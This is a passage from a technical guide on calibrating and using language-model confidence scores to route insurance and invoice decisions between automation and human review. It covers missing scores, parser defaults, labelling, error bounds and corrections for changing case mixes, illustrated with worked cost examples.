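**The signal is missing mainly on hard cases.** On a long or confusing claim, the model may reach its length limit before giving the confidence figure, or write a paragraph of qualifications instead of following the requested format. The operator can also cause this by varying the reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide describes how to raise it for difficult work and lower it for routine requests. If the insurer did this with a model that returns log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", only the routine claims would have a signal.

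Suppose that 500 of the insurer's 10,000 replies lack a score. If they were a random sample, about 50 of the decisions would be wrong. If they were mostly hard claims, 200 might be. An evaluation that leaves them out would find 800 errors in the other 9,500 decisions and report an accuracy of 91.6% instead of 90%. To detect this, the operator needs labelled decisions from cases both with and without a score. Without labels, the operator can at least check whether the missing scores cluster among long documents, particular claim types or requests with high reasoning effort.

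### Everything automated or everything reviewed

If the insurer loses the score altogether, it can act on every claim without review, and 1,000 wrong decisions will take effect each month instead of 120. Or it can review every claim, doing 10,000 reviews instead of 4,000. As with the invoice company, either option can cost far more than reviewing only the doubtful cases.

A programmer can make this choice by accident. Many programs store a missing number as NaN ("not a number") and treat any comparison that asks whether NaN is above, below or equal to another value as false. The rules "review if the score is below 0.90" and "act if the score is at least 0.90" therefore give the same result for every actual score but different results for a missing one. A claim without a score goes through automatically under the first rule and goes to a person under the second.

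In the logs, coverage jumps to 100% or drops to 0%, usually on the day someone changes a model, a setting or a library. Staff soon notice a drop to 0% because the review queue fills up. A jump to 100% is easier to miss because it looks like a productivity gain until customers complain or someone audits the decisions. An alarm for unusually high or low coverage would catch both.

An operator may not be able to tell from the response code that log-probabilities are missing. In tests reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 forum thread, some requests to GPT-5 models returned the standard success code but no log-probabilities. Others failed with a general server error whose message contained advice to retry but no mention of log-probabilities. The operator should record whether each reply contained log-probabilities, separately from whether the request succeeded.

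### Placeholders treated as measurements

Programmers often fill a missing field with a default so that later steps do not fail. If that default is 1.0, the claim passes any threshold. Suppose the 500 claims without a score are all hard ones that the insurer would otherwise have reviewed, and the model decides 200 of them wrongly. The system now automates 6,500 claims with 320 errors, and the error rate among automated claims rises from 2% to 4.9%. If 500 scores had gone missing at random, the rate would have risen only to about 2.6%, because most of those claims would have passed anyway.

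A default of "medium", which a system might convert to 0.5, is safer because it usually sends the case to a person. But when the insurer later checks how often "medium" decisions are right, it will be mixing cases in which the model expressed moderate confidence with cases in which the software found no confidence rating. If both are recorded the same way and nobody kept the original replies, the insurer can't separate them.

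Placeholders appear in logs as a spike at one exact value that matches nothing in the original replies. Some are easy to recognise, such as the log-probabilities of −9999 that are the subject of a March 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum. That value is effectively a probability of zero, and one such value would ruin an average over a whole reply. A placeholder of 1.0 is harder to spot, because a real probability can also round to 1.0 after the model has reasoned. The safest practice is to leave the score blank, record why it is missing and send the case to review.

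### Parsers that supply a decision

A parser turns a model's text into fields such as "decision" and "confidence". When it cannot read a reply, it may fill in both fields with default values. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) describe such a rule in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*. They used GPT-5.4 mini to decide which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. The prompt asked for a decision, a confidence of high, medium or low, and a short reason. If the reply did not have this structure, the parser recorded "exclude" with medium confidence.

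The paper presents this rule as protection against variations in format and does not report how often it applied. Only 369 of the 6,932 papers, about 5%, belonged in the reviews, so a default of "exclude" would be right about 95% of the time if unreadable replies were a random sample. The rule therefore looks harmless when judged by accuracy, but every error it makes removes a relevant paper from the review, which is the error screening most needs to avoid.

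The same default would do more visible damage at the insurer. The audit figures imply that 8,200 of the 10,000 claims deserve payment, made up of 7,600 the model rightly approves and 600 it wrongly declines. If 300 replies are unreadable and the parser records each as "decline", about 246 of those declines are wrong at that rate. If the default confidence is "medium", they go to a reviewer, who sees a recommendation the model never made and may well accept it. If the default is "high", all 246 take effect.

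Rahgozar and Mortezaagha converted high, medium and low confidence to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 and reported an average ROC area of 0.53 for the basic prompt. This is close to chance, but it is weak evidence that the confidence was useless, because the calculation appears to test whether high confidence predicts that a paper belongs in the review rather than whether the decision is right. If so, it counts a confident and correct exclusion as a failure.

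They also tested whether the model could resolve uncertain cases when prompted again. If its reply gave medium or low confidence, or used words such as "unclear" or "borderline", the system prompted it to reconsider and added information from a separate classifier. The system did this for 22% of papers, and no decision changed. The parser also defaulted to "medium" when it couldn't read a reply, so some of these papers may have been included for that reason rather than because the model's reply expressed uncertainty.

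The paper concludes that models cannot screen their own uncertain decisions in this way, but its token counts are lower than expected. The two-step method used an average of 323 tokens per paper, one fewer than the single-request method, although a second request for 22% of papers should have raised the average to about 400. The software stored replies for reuse. If it reused the first reply as the second, the method would also produce exactly zero changes. The original replies need to be checked before anyone relies on the result.

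When a parser fills in default values, the resulting log records usually have the same decision, the same confidence and an empty reason. The operator can count these records and compare them with the original text. A sudden rise in their number often follows a change of prompt or model. Recording "unreadable" as a separate outcome is better, because it prevents defaults from being mistaken for decisions.

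### Thresholds copied from another model

Keeping the old threshold after switching models can raise the error rate among automated decisions, even if both models return scores on the same scale. Suppose the insurer switches to a model that is also right on 90% of claims but gives higher scores. At the old threshold of 0.90, 8,000 claims now pass, and 480 of those decisions are wrong. The error rate among automated decisions has tripled from 2% to 6%, although overall accuracy is unchanged.

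Hsiao's results show that models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. Ten models, given the same prompt, judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and stated their confidence. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, was between 80.6% and 83.3%, but their calibration error, a version of ECE with equal-sized groups, ranged from 8.0% for GPT-4o to 17.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error rose from 9.7% for GPT-5.2 to 12.7% for GPT-5.4, so operators need to recheck calibration even after an upgrade within one family. They also have to measure what happens at a particular threshold on their own cases, because these averages don't show it.

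A model can also change without the operator switching models, so an unchanged model name does not guarantee an unchanged score. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months by requesting the log-probabilities of a single token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and a shift in log-probabilities does not necessarily affect decisions or move them across a threshold.

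The same problem arises when an operator replaces one confidence signal with another. A threshold of 0.90 chosen for probabilities computed from log-probabilities can't be carried over to the model's stated confidence, although both run from 0 to 1.

A copied threshold shows up in the logs as a change in coverage and in the distribution of scores on the day of the switch. In the example, coverage rises from 60% to 80%. The rise in errors isn't visible until someone audits the automated decisions. If coverage happens to stay at 60% with the new model, the logs may look normal even though different claims are passing.

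### Random review and fixed quotas

Without a score, an organisation may review a fixed share of cases, such as every tenth one. Errors are then about as common in the reviewed cases as in the rest. If the insurer reviews 4,000 claims at random, it sees about 400 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, and the other 600 take effect. When it used its score to choose the 4,000 claims, it reviewed 880 of the wrong decisions and missed 120. To miss only 120 with random selection, it would have to review 8,800 claims.

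A smaller quota offers little protection. Reviewing every tenth claim would cover about 100 errors and leave 900. The sample is still useful as an audit, because 1,000 randomly chosen decisions are enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. It should not be treated as a safeguard for the unreviewed claims.

The operator can detect random review in the logs by comparing the error rate in the queue with the error rate in an audit of automated cases. At the insurer, these rates were 22% and 2% with a score, and both would be about 10% with random selection. Both groups should get the same careful audit, because counting how often ordinary reviewers change a decision would miss the errors they accept.

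The same comparison with a random sample shows whether a weak signal is worth having. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's separate classifier marked 14.5% of papers as uncertain, and these contained 21.1% of the papers that belonged in the reviews. A random 14.5% would have contained about 14.5% of them. The classifier was meant to find relevant papers, not wrong decisions, but a signal for either has to find more of them than a random sample of equal size.

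## Calibrating from labelled decisions when there is no score at all

When a model returns no usable signal, an organisation can check a sample of the model's past decisions, measure how often it was right on each kind of case, and use that accuracy as the confidence score for new cases of the same kind. This can work better than reviewing cases at random, but it requires labelled decisions, which no analysis of the model's output can fully replace.

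### Why some labels are unavoidable

Suppose the invoice company's model approves 7,000 invoices for payment in a week and refuses 3,000. In one possible world, all 10,000 decisions are right. In another, the documents are identical, but 800 decisions are wrong because of facts the documents don't show, such as goods that never arrived or an apparent duplicate charge that was for a second delivery. The model's input and output are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the output must give the same estimate of the error rate, and that estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. This applies to methods based on log-probabilities, stated confidence or repeated answers.

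Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, counts how many possible results remain once a model's answers are known. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 286 possible results, which differ in how many cases are truly "yes" and how many of each kind the model gets right. If the model answered "yes" four times and "no" six times, only 35 remain. These include every combination of zero to four correct "yes" answers and zero to six correct "no" answers, so the accuracy could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding a second model helps a little, because two models that disagree cannot both be perfect, but if they agree on everything, no accuracy is ruled out.

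An assumption can take the place of labels, if it is true. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates accuracy from the predictions of several classifiers by assuming a form of independence between them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that some assumption is always necessary when the new cases differ from the old ones. Even someone who knew everything about the old cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new cases except the right answers could not work out a model's accuracy on the new ones without an assumption that settles how likely each answer is for each new case.

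Two common assumptions about how the invoices have changed can give different estimates of the error rate from the same data. One is that an invoice with given contents is as likely to be payable as before. The other is that payable and non-payable invoices each look as they did before, but their proportions have changed. The company needs new labels to find out which assumption, if either, holds.

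### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should be a random draw from all recent decisions made with the current model and prompt. A sample from a review queue would overstate the error rate if the queue collects doubtful cases. A sample of complaints would miss many errors, since a supplier who receives money by mistake may not report it.

The company can sample approvals and refusals separately to get enough labels for each, but then it has to weight the results. Suppose it labels 250 of each and finds 10 wrong approvals and 43 wrong refusals. The raw error rate is 53 out of 500, or 10.6%. Weighting by the week's 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals gives an error rate for the week of 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 17.2% ≈ 8%.

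Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, and that treating them as independent can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of invoices per supplier and r is the correlation between errors on invoices from the same supplier. With ten invoices from each of 50 suppliers and a correlation of 0.1, 500 labels are worth about 263 independent ones.

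Labellers should not see the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of showing it to 410 online workers, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. The researchers treated the majority view of five workers as correct and scored GPT-4 against it using F1, a measure that rewards finding the right themes and avoiding wrong ones. With the same answers, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had. The suggestions did not save time. The effect may be smaller when experts check invoices, because the task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, but blind labelling avoids the risk.

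*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, used a language model as a judge and had people check its verdicts. The paper acknowledges that the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls the labels towards it. A safer form shows only the case and asks what the outcome should be, and software can then compare the answer with the model's decision.

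Labellers also make mistakes, and these matter most when the model is accurate. Suppose the model is wrong on 4% of approvals and a labeller gives the wrong answer on 2% of invoices, independently of the model. The measured error rate is then 0.04 × 0.98 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.8%. This is above the company's 5% break-even point (the cost rule's threshold of 0.95), so the company could decide to review every approval only because of labelling mistakes.

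Two people should therefore label each invoice independently, with a third settling disagreements. Lonkar recommends keeping the original labels and recording why they differ, because the cause may be a labeller's slip, an unclear document, an unclear rule or a contradiction in the source. If the evidence doesn't settle the answer, the label should be "ambiguous" instead of a forced choice. The company should report the number of ambiguous cases, since leaving them out would probably make the model look better.

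### Group accuracy as a confidence score

The next step is to group the labelled decisions by facts that are available before the system acts. These can include the decision itself, the type of invoice, its source and length, and any rule it triggers, such as a total that does not match the purchase order. A supplier's later complaint cannot be used for grouping, because that information is not available when the system acts. Each new case gets the measured accuracy of its group as its score.

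The simplest version groups cases by decision alone. Suppose labels show that 4% of the company's approvals and 17.3% of its refusals are wrong, which together account for the 800 weekly errors. Every approval then gets a score of 0.96 and every refusal a score of 0.827. At a threshold of 0.95, the system acts on the approvals and sends the refusals to reviewers. Each week, the 280 wrong approvals cost $56,000 and the 3,000 reviews cost $30,000, including the cost of errors that remain after review.

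| Policy | Weekly cost |
|---|---|
| Act on every decision | $160,000 |
| Review every decision | $100,000 |
| Act on approvals, review refusals | $86,000 |
| Act on the 6,000 cases that a good score selects, review the rest | $52,000 |

These scores are calibrated almost by construction. If 96% of approvals in a random sample are right, then about 96% of the decisions scored 0.96 will be right, as long as the cases and the model stay the same. Sampling error is the main source of miscalibration at first. The scores are also calibrated separately for approvals and refusals, whereas a single score of 0.92, the overall accuracy, is calibrated only for the two combined.

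Ranking is the weak point. All 7,000 approvals have the same score, so the score does not separate the 280 wrong ones from the rest. The ROC area is about 0.69, all of which comes from the difference between approvals and refusals. The score is also coarse, with only two values.

Better groups improve the ranking. Suppose 6,000 of the approvals are for established suppliers and 150 of them are wrong (2.5%), while 1,000 are for new suppliers and 130 are wrong (13%). Although the average error rate is 4%, acting on an approval for a new supplier costs $26 per invoice on average, compared with $10 for review. If the company also reviews approvals for new suppliers, its weekly cost falls from $86,000 to $70,000. This is nearly halfway to the $52,000 achieved with a good score, without any confidence signal from the model.

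Software can also look for the groups. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a decision tree to predict when another model would be wrong. A decision tree splits cases by one feature after another, and each end point is a group of similar cases with its own accuracy. The tree's predictions of whether the other model had erred were right only 66% of the time, so its groups only partly separated right decisions from wrong ones.

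An operator who tries this should use one set of labels to find the groups and another to measure their accuracy, because a search through many possible groups will find some that look accurate by luck. The labels should also come from cases outside the model's training data. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, the original model was right on 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones.

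### How many labels a group needs

A measured accuracy of 96% could come from a group whose true accuracy is 94%. To decide whether acting on a group is safe, the company needs an upper limit on its error rate. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives one. If a sample of n decisions contains k errors, the bound U at 95% confidence is the error rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing k errors or fewer:

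Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions out of n. With no errors, only one term remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Lonkar rearranges this to find the number of labels that would support an error rate below a target t:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − t)

For t = 5%, the result is 58.4, so the company needs 59 labels. Quality Digest gives the same figure for factory inspection, where the formula is called the success run theorem. The second row of the table comes from solving the full equation for one error.

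| Errors found | Labels needed for "below 5%" | "Below 2%" | "Below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |

The smallest samples require little labelling, but groups with an acceptable error rate often fail the test. If 4% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 9% chance of containing no errors, so the company would usually fail to show that the rate is below 5% even though it is. The company should choose the sample size in advance, because adding labels until the bound looks good enough gives a group with too many errors repeated chances to pass.

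Suppose the company labels 500 approvals and finds 20 errors. The measured rate is 4%, but the bound is 5.8%, so the company cannot conclude that the true rate is below the 5% break-even point. If the true rate were 5%, about 18% of such samples would contain 20 errors or fewer. To get the bound below 5% with 500 labels, the company could have no more than 16 errors. If the measured rate stayed at 4%, it would need about 1,350 labels.

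The company might reasonably automate approvals before it has that many. Its best estimate of the error rate is still about 4%, and at that rate acting on approvals saves $14,000 a week compared with reviewing them. If the rate were really 5.8%, acting would lose about $11,000 a week. A company that only wants the lowest expected cost can accept that risk, but one that has promised an auditor or regulator an error rate below 5% cannot. Even at $20 each, 1,350 labels would cost $27,000, about two weeks of the expected saving.

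The exact bound is conservative. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of calculating such limits on simulated data and found that exact intervals were wider than necessary. They prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples. For 20 errors in 500, the Wilson limit is 5.7%, which leads to the same conclusion.

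They advise against the "plus or minus" formula based on the normal distribution. With 100 cases, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample has no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so 59 labelled decisions with no errors would imply that the model never fails.

These figures assume the company tests one group. If it tests ten groups at 95% confidence, each bad group has its own chance of passing by luck. Splitting the 5% allowance equally among the ten raises the number of clean labels needed per group from 59 to 104. Searching over many thresholds creates the same problem.

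### Shrinkage for small groups

Narrow groups soon run short of labels. Suppose only 12 labelled refusals are for invoices in a foreign currency, and all 12 are right. The measured accuracy is 100%, but the exact bound still allows an error rate of up to 22%. The 12 labels are useful evidence, but they don't justify a score of 1.00 for these invoices.

Shrinkage combines the group's result with the accuracy of a larger group that contains it:

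score = (r + k·a) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of labels in the small group, r is how many of those decisions are right, and a is the accuracy of the larger group. The weight k has the same effect as adding k labels with accuracy a. With a = 0.827 and k = 20, the estimate for the foreign-currency refusals is (12 + 16.5) / 32 = 0.89. For a group with 400 labels and 98% accuracy, the estimate would only drop from 0.98 to 0.97.

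The right weight depends on how much the groups' true accuracies differ. A common choice is k = a(1 − a)/v − 1, where v is the variance of those accuracies. If their standard deviation is eight percentage points, k is about 21. The observed accuracies vary more than the true ones because small samples are noisy, so the company has to subtract the variance due to noise first or k will be too small. It can also try several values of k and keep the one with the lowest Brier score on labels it has set aside.

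The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend shrinks the estimate towards 50% by, in effect, adding one right and one wrong decision to the sample. The company already knows that its refusals are right about 83% of the time, so shrinking towards 83% is better.

Shrinkage reduces error on average across the groups, but it can give a misleading score for an unusual group. If only 7 of the 12 foreign-currency refusals were right, the measured accuracy would be 0.58 but the shrunken score would be 0.74, which is too high if the model really does have trouble with foreign currencies. A high shrunken score also doesn't prove that a group is safe to automate, because part of the score comes from other groups. If the company needs a strict limit on errors, it should apply the exact bound to the group's own labels, or review the group's decisions until it has more labels.

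### When the mix of cases changes

Group accuracies can become wrong even if the model still recognises each kind of case as well as before. In a normal week, 7,240 of the company's 10,000 invoices should be paid. The model correctly approves 6,720 of these and wrongly refuses 520, so its sensitivity, the share of payable invoices it approves, is 92.8%. Its specificity, the share of the other invoices it refuses, is 89.9%.

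Suppose a wave of false invoices cuts the payable share from 72.4% to 50%, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Normal week | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Payable invoices | 72.4% | 50% |
| Approvals | 7,000 | 5,148 |
| Errors among approvals | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| Errors among refusals | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Because more of the invoices are now bad, the model wrongly approves more of them and wrongly refuses fewer. Approvals have become less reliable than refusals, although overall accuracy has hardly changed. If the company keeps acting on approvals and reviewing refusals, its weekly cost rises to about $150,000, which is $50,000 more than reviewing everything. The company can see without any labels that approvals have fallen from 70% to 51% of decisions, and this should prompt it to take a new sample.

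### Correcting overall rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction can estimate the new share of payable invoices from the model's decisions. Let θ be that share, p the share the model approves, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, approvals consist of payable invoices that the model recognises and other invoices that it approves by mistake:

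p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

After the change, the model approves 51.5% of invoices, so θ = (0.515 + 0.899 − 1) / (0.899 + 0.928 − 1) ≈ 0.50. The company can use this value of θ to recalculate the accuracy of approvals and refusals without labelling the new invoices.

This works only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Suppose the false invoices are also more convincing, and specificity falls to 80%. The model would then approve 56.4% of invoices. Using the old specificity, the company would estimate that 56% of invoices are payable and 7.9% of approvals are wrong, when the true figures are 50% and 17.7%. The company could not detect this mistake from the model's output, so it needs new labels.

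Researchers first used this correction to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and now use it when one language model judges another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of answers it accepts overstates accuracy when fewer than 75% of the answers are right and understates it when more are. The paper also provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Under its variance formula, 500 random labels from a normal week would give the invoice company's estimate of 50% a margin of about 3.6 percentage points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, because only about 138 of the 500 invoices would be non-payable.

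With very few labels of one kind, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels to work from, with 164 pairs of review comments, 70 similar and 94 not. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and notes that this assumes the rates are constant across the whole set.

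The smaller the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, the more the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. The denominator is 0.83 for the invoice company. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for judges of answers to exam questions. For one judge of biology answers, it was 0.38 when Qwen 2.5 had written them and only 0.09 when Gemma 3 had. At 0.09, an input error has about nine times as much effect as it would at the company. Using the same correction for both models can also reverse a comparison between them. In Fiedler's case study, one such estimate put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. An operator who changes models should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity again.

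Prediction-powered inference starts from the labelled cases and uses the model's decisions on the unlabelled ones to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

estimate = labelled share + λ × (model's share in all cases − model's share in the labelled sample)

Suppose 71% of 500 labelled invoices from a normal week are payable. The model approved 68.8% of those 500 but 70% of all 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too few payable invoices. The method uses the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.75 here, so the estimate is 0.71 + 0.75 × (0.70 − 0.688) = 0.719. At this model's accuracy, 500 labels combined with the model's decisions are about as informative as 1,300 labels used alone.

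Fiedler found that PPI++ works better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge is poor, but it needs labels for the particular model being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that methods like PPI++ can be biased when the labelled cases differ from the new ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on the right answer.

Neither method produces a confidence score for a single case. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only the number of approvals, so the estimate would be the same whichever approvals were wrong. PPI++ does not improve the estimated error rate among approvals, because the model approved every invoice in that group, labelled or not. The term in brackets is therefore zero, and only the labelled error rate remains. To separate good approvals from bad ones, the company needs more information about each case, such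 as whether the supplier is new.

### Showing group accuracy to reviewers

Group accuracy might also help the people who review cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends telling doctors how an AI performed on similar past cases. The article relies on a study of 272 people and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

Participants in the study by Behzad and colleagues were members of the US public, not doctors. They judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with or without advice from a model that was right 80% of the time.

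| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Advice and a confidence score for the case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI advice. Accuracy on similar cases added 2.5 percentage points over advice alone, which could be chance with only about 50 people in each group. A confidence score did at least as well, so the study supports using group accuracy mainly when no such score exists.

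The results for wrong advice do not support the medical article's stronger claim. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleadingly high figure. On those errors, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases had about 1.9 times the odds of following the wrong advice as people who saw only the advice. The odds were 2.8 times as high for people who saw a confidence score, but the difference between the accuracy and confidence-score groups was not statistically significant. When the figure was low, showing accuracy on similar cases reduced the odds of following wrong advice by about 45%.

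The invoice company's reviewers would mostly see low accuracy figures, because the system acts on the high-accuracy groups without review. A note that 17% of similar refusals were wrong could therefore make them check more carefully. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and reviewers at work seldom do.

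## Asking the model to state its confidence

Group accuracy gives every case of the same kind the same score. To score two approvals for established suppliers differently, the invoice company needs a signal about each case. The cheapest such signal is the model's stated confidence, which works with any service that returns text and adds only a few tokens to the reply.

### Ways of asking

| Format | What the invoice company would ask for |
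|---|---|
| Number with the decision | Pay or refuse, and a figure from 0 to 100 for how likely the decision is to be right |
| Number in a second request | The decision first; then, with the invoice and that decision shown again, a figure |
| Words | The decision and a phrase from a fixed list, such as "almost certain" or "likely" |
| Figure for each option | Confidence in "pay" and, separately, confidence in "refuse" |
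| Probability of one outcome | The probability that this invoice should be paid |

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the first three formats and a variant in which the model lists several guesses with a probability for each. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the second format and shows the model its whole earlier response, not only the short answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks about each of four options in turn, which also reveals how confident the model is in wrong answers. The four figures may not add up to 1, so the company would have to rescale them. Xie and colleagues describe a method that asks the model multiple-choice questions about its own answer, instead of asking for a number, and averages the results.

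When a model states its confidence in words, each phrase has to be converted to a number before a threshold can be applied. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. One took the number for each phrase from a survey of 123 people, and the other used the measured accuracy of the answers that came with that phrase. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey and 0.064 with measured accuracy. The second conversion is the group-accuracy method with phrases as the groups.

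The model can state its confidence before or after it reasons. As with log-probabilities, a figure that follows a written argument for one answer may be too high. Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Newer models, which reason before they reply, may differ. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the improvement over low effort may come from better answers.

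### Why researchers expected overconfidence

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. Tian and colleagues explain why this second step could damage calibration. Suppose 70% of invoices with a certain wording deserve payment. A model trained to predict text does best by giving "pay" a probability of 0.70, but a model trained on preferences gets the most reward by putting nearly all its probability on the answer people prefer. When Tian and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, preference training generally made its log-probabilities less well calibrated.

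That argument concerns log-probabilities, and researchers became interested in stated confidence partly to get around the problem. Stated figures are likely to be too high for separate reasons. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, suggest that models imitate the way people write about confidence, with high, round percentages. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Kalai and colleagues on grading. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for admitting doubt, so a model trained to do well on it learns to guess.

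### Findings from 2022 to 2024

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state a probability with each answer to elementary mathematics problems. The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question outside the training set, and were not just a restatement of the model's log-probabilities. But this method required extra training.

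Tian and colleagues showed that asking a model for its confidence could work. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They used agreement between samples because the services did not return log-probabilities, so they did not compare stated confidence with log-probabilities directly. Asking for four guesses instead of one cut GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. It improved ranking much less, raising the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage from 0.744 to 0.763. Asking for four guesses is also of little use for a decision with two outcomes, because only two guesses are possible.

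Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. They tested five models on eight datasets and found that most stated confidence levels fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4. The ROC area for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 for GPT-3, which is close to chance, and 0.63 for GPT-4. They tried several prompts, including one that asked for confidence in a separate conversation, but none was consistently the best.

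One of their results shows how calibration can improve without any gain in ranking. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right 93.6% of the time and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the identical scores could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### Few distinct values

Sun and colleagues asked how many thresholds a score offers. They compared seven ways of building a score on 25 model-dataset pairs, using nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. One method took the model's stated confidence from a single request and converted it to a probability of yes. The others combined ten requests per case, either ten rewordings of the question or ten narrower sub-questions, such as whether the text explicitly supports the answer. Some used plain averages, and others used weights learned from labelled cases.

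Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6. In the median pairing, 58% of cases shared the most common value. After learned weighting and rescaling, the sub-question score took up to 282 values, with a median of 228, and 3% of cases shared the most common one.

The table uses invented numbers to show what a coarse score could look like for the invoice company. The score has six values, and 58% of the invoices share one of them.

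| Stated confidence | Invoices | Wrong | Coverage with the threshold here | Automated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2,400 | 24 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 5,800 | 348 | 82% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 150 | 92% | 5.7% |
| 0.85 | 500 | 130 | 97% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 88 | 99% | 7.5% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 100% | 8.0% |

On a plot of error rate against coverage, these are six separate points, which Sun and colleagues compare to a staircase. Suppose the company wants to automate the 70% of invoices with the highest scores. It can take all 2,400 that scored 0.98, but then it needs 4,600 of the 5,800 that scored 0.95, and it can't use the score to choose among them. A threshold of 0.95 automates 82% of invoices, and any higher threshold automates 24% or none.

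Asking for more decimal places does not help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, the extra digits were mostly noise, and ranking became worse in all six pairings they tested. For GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, their ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found similar clustering in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 100, six models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. For every model tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than 0 to 100, but it allows at most 21 values, so it does not solve the granularity problem. Starting the scale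 at 60 made the scores worse, because the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out.

### How good the ranking is

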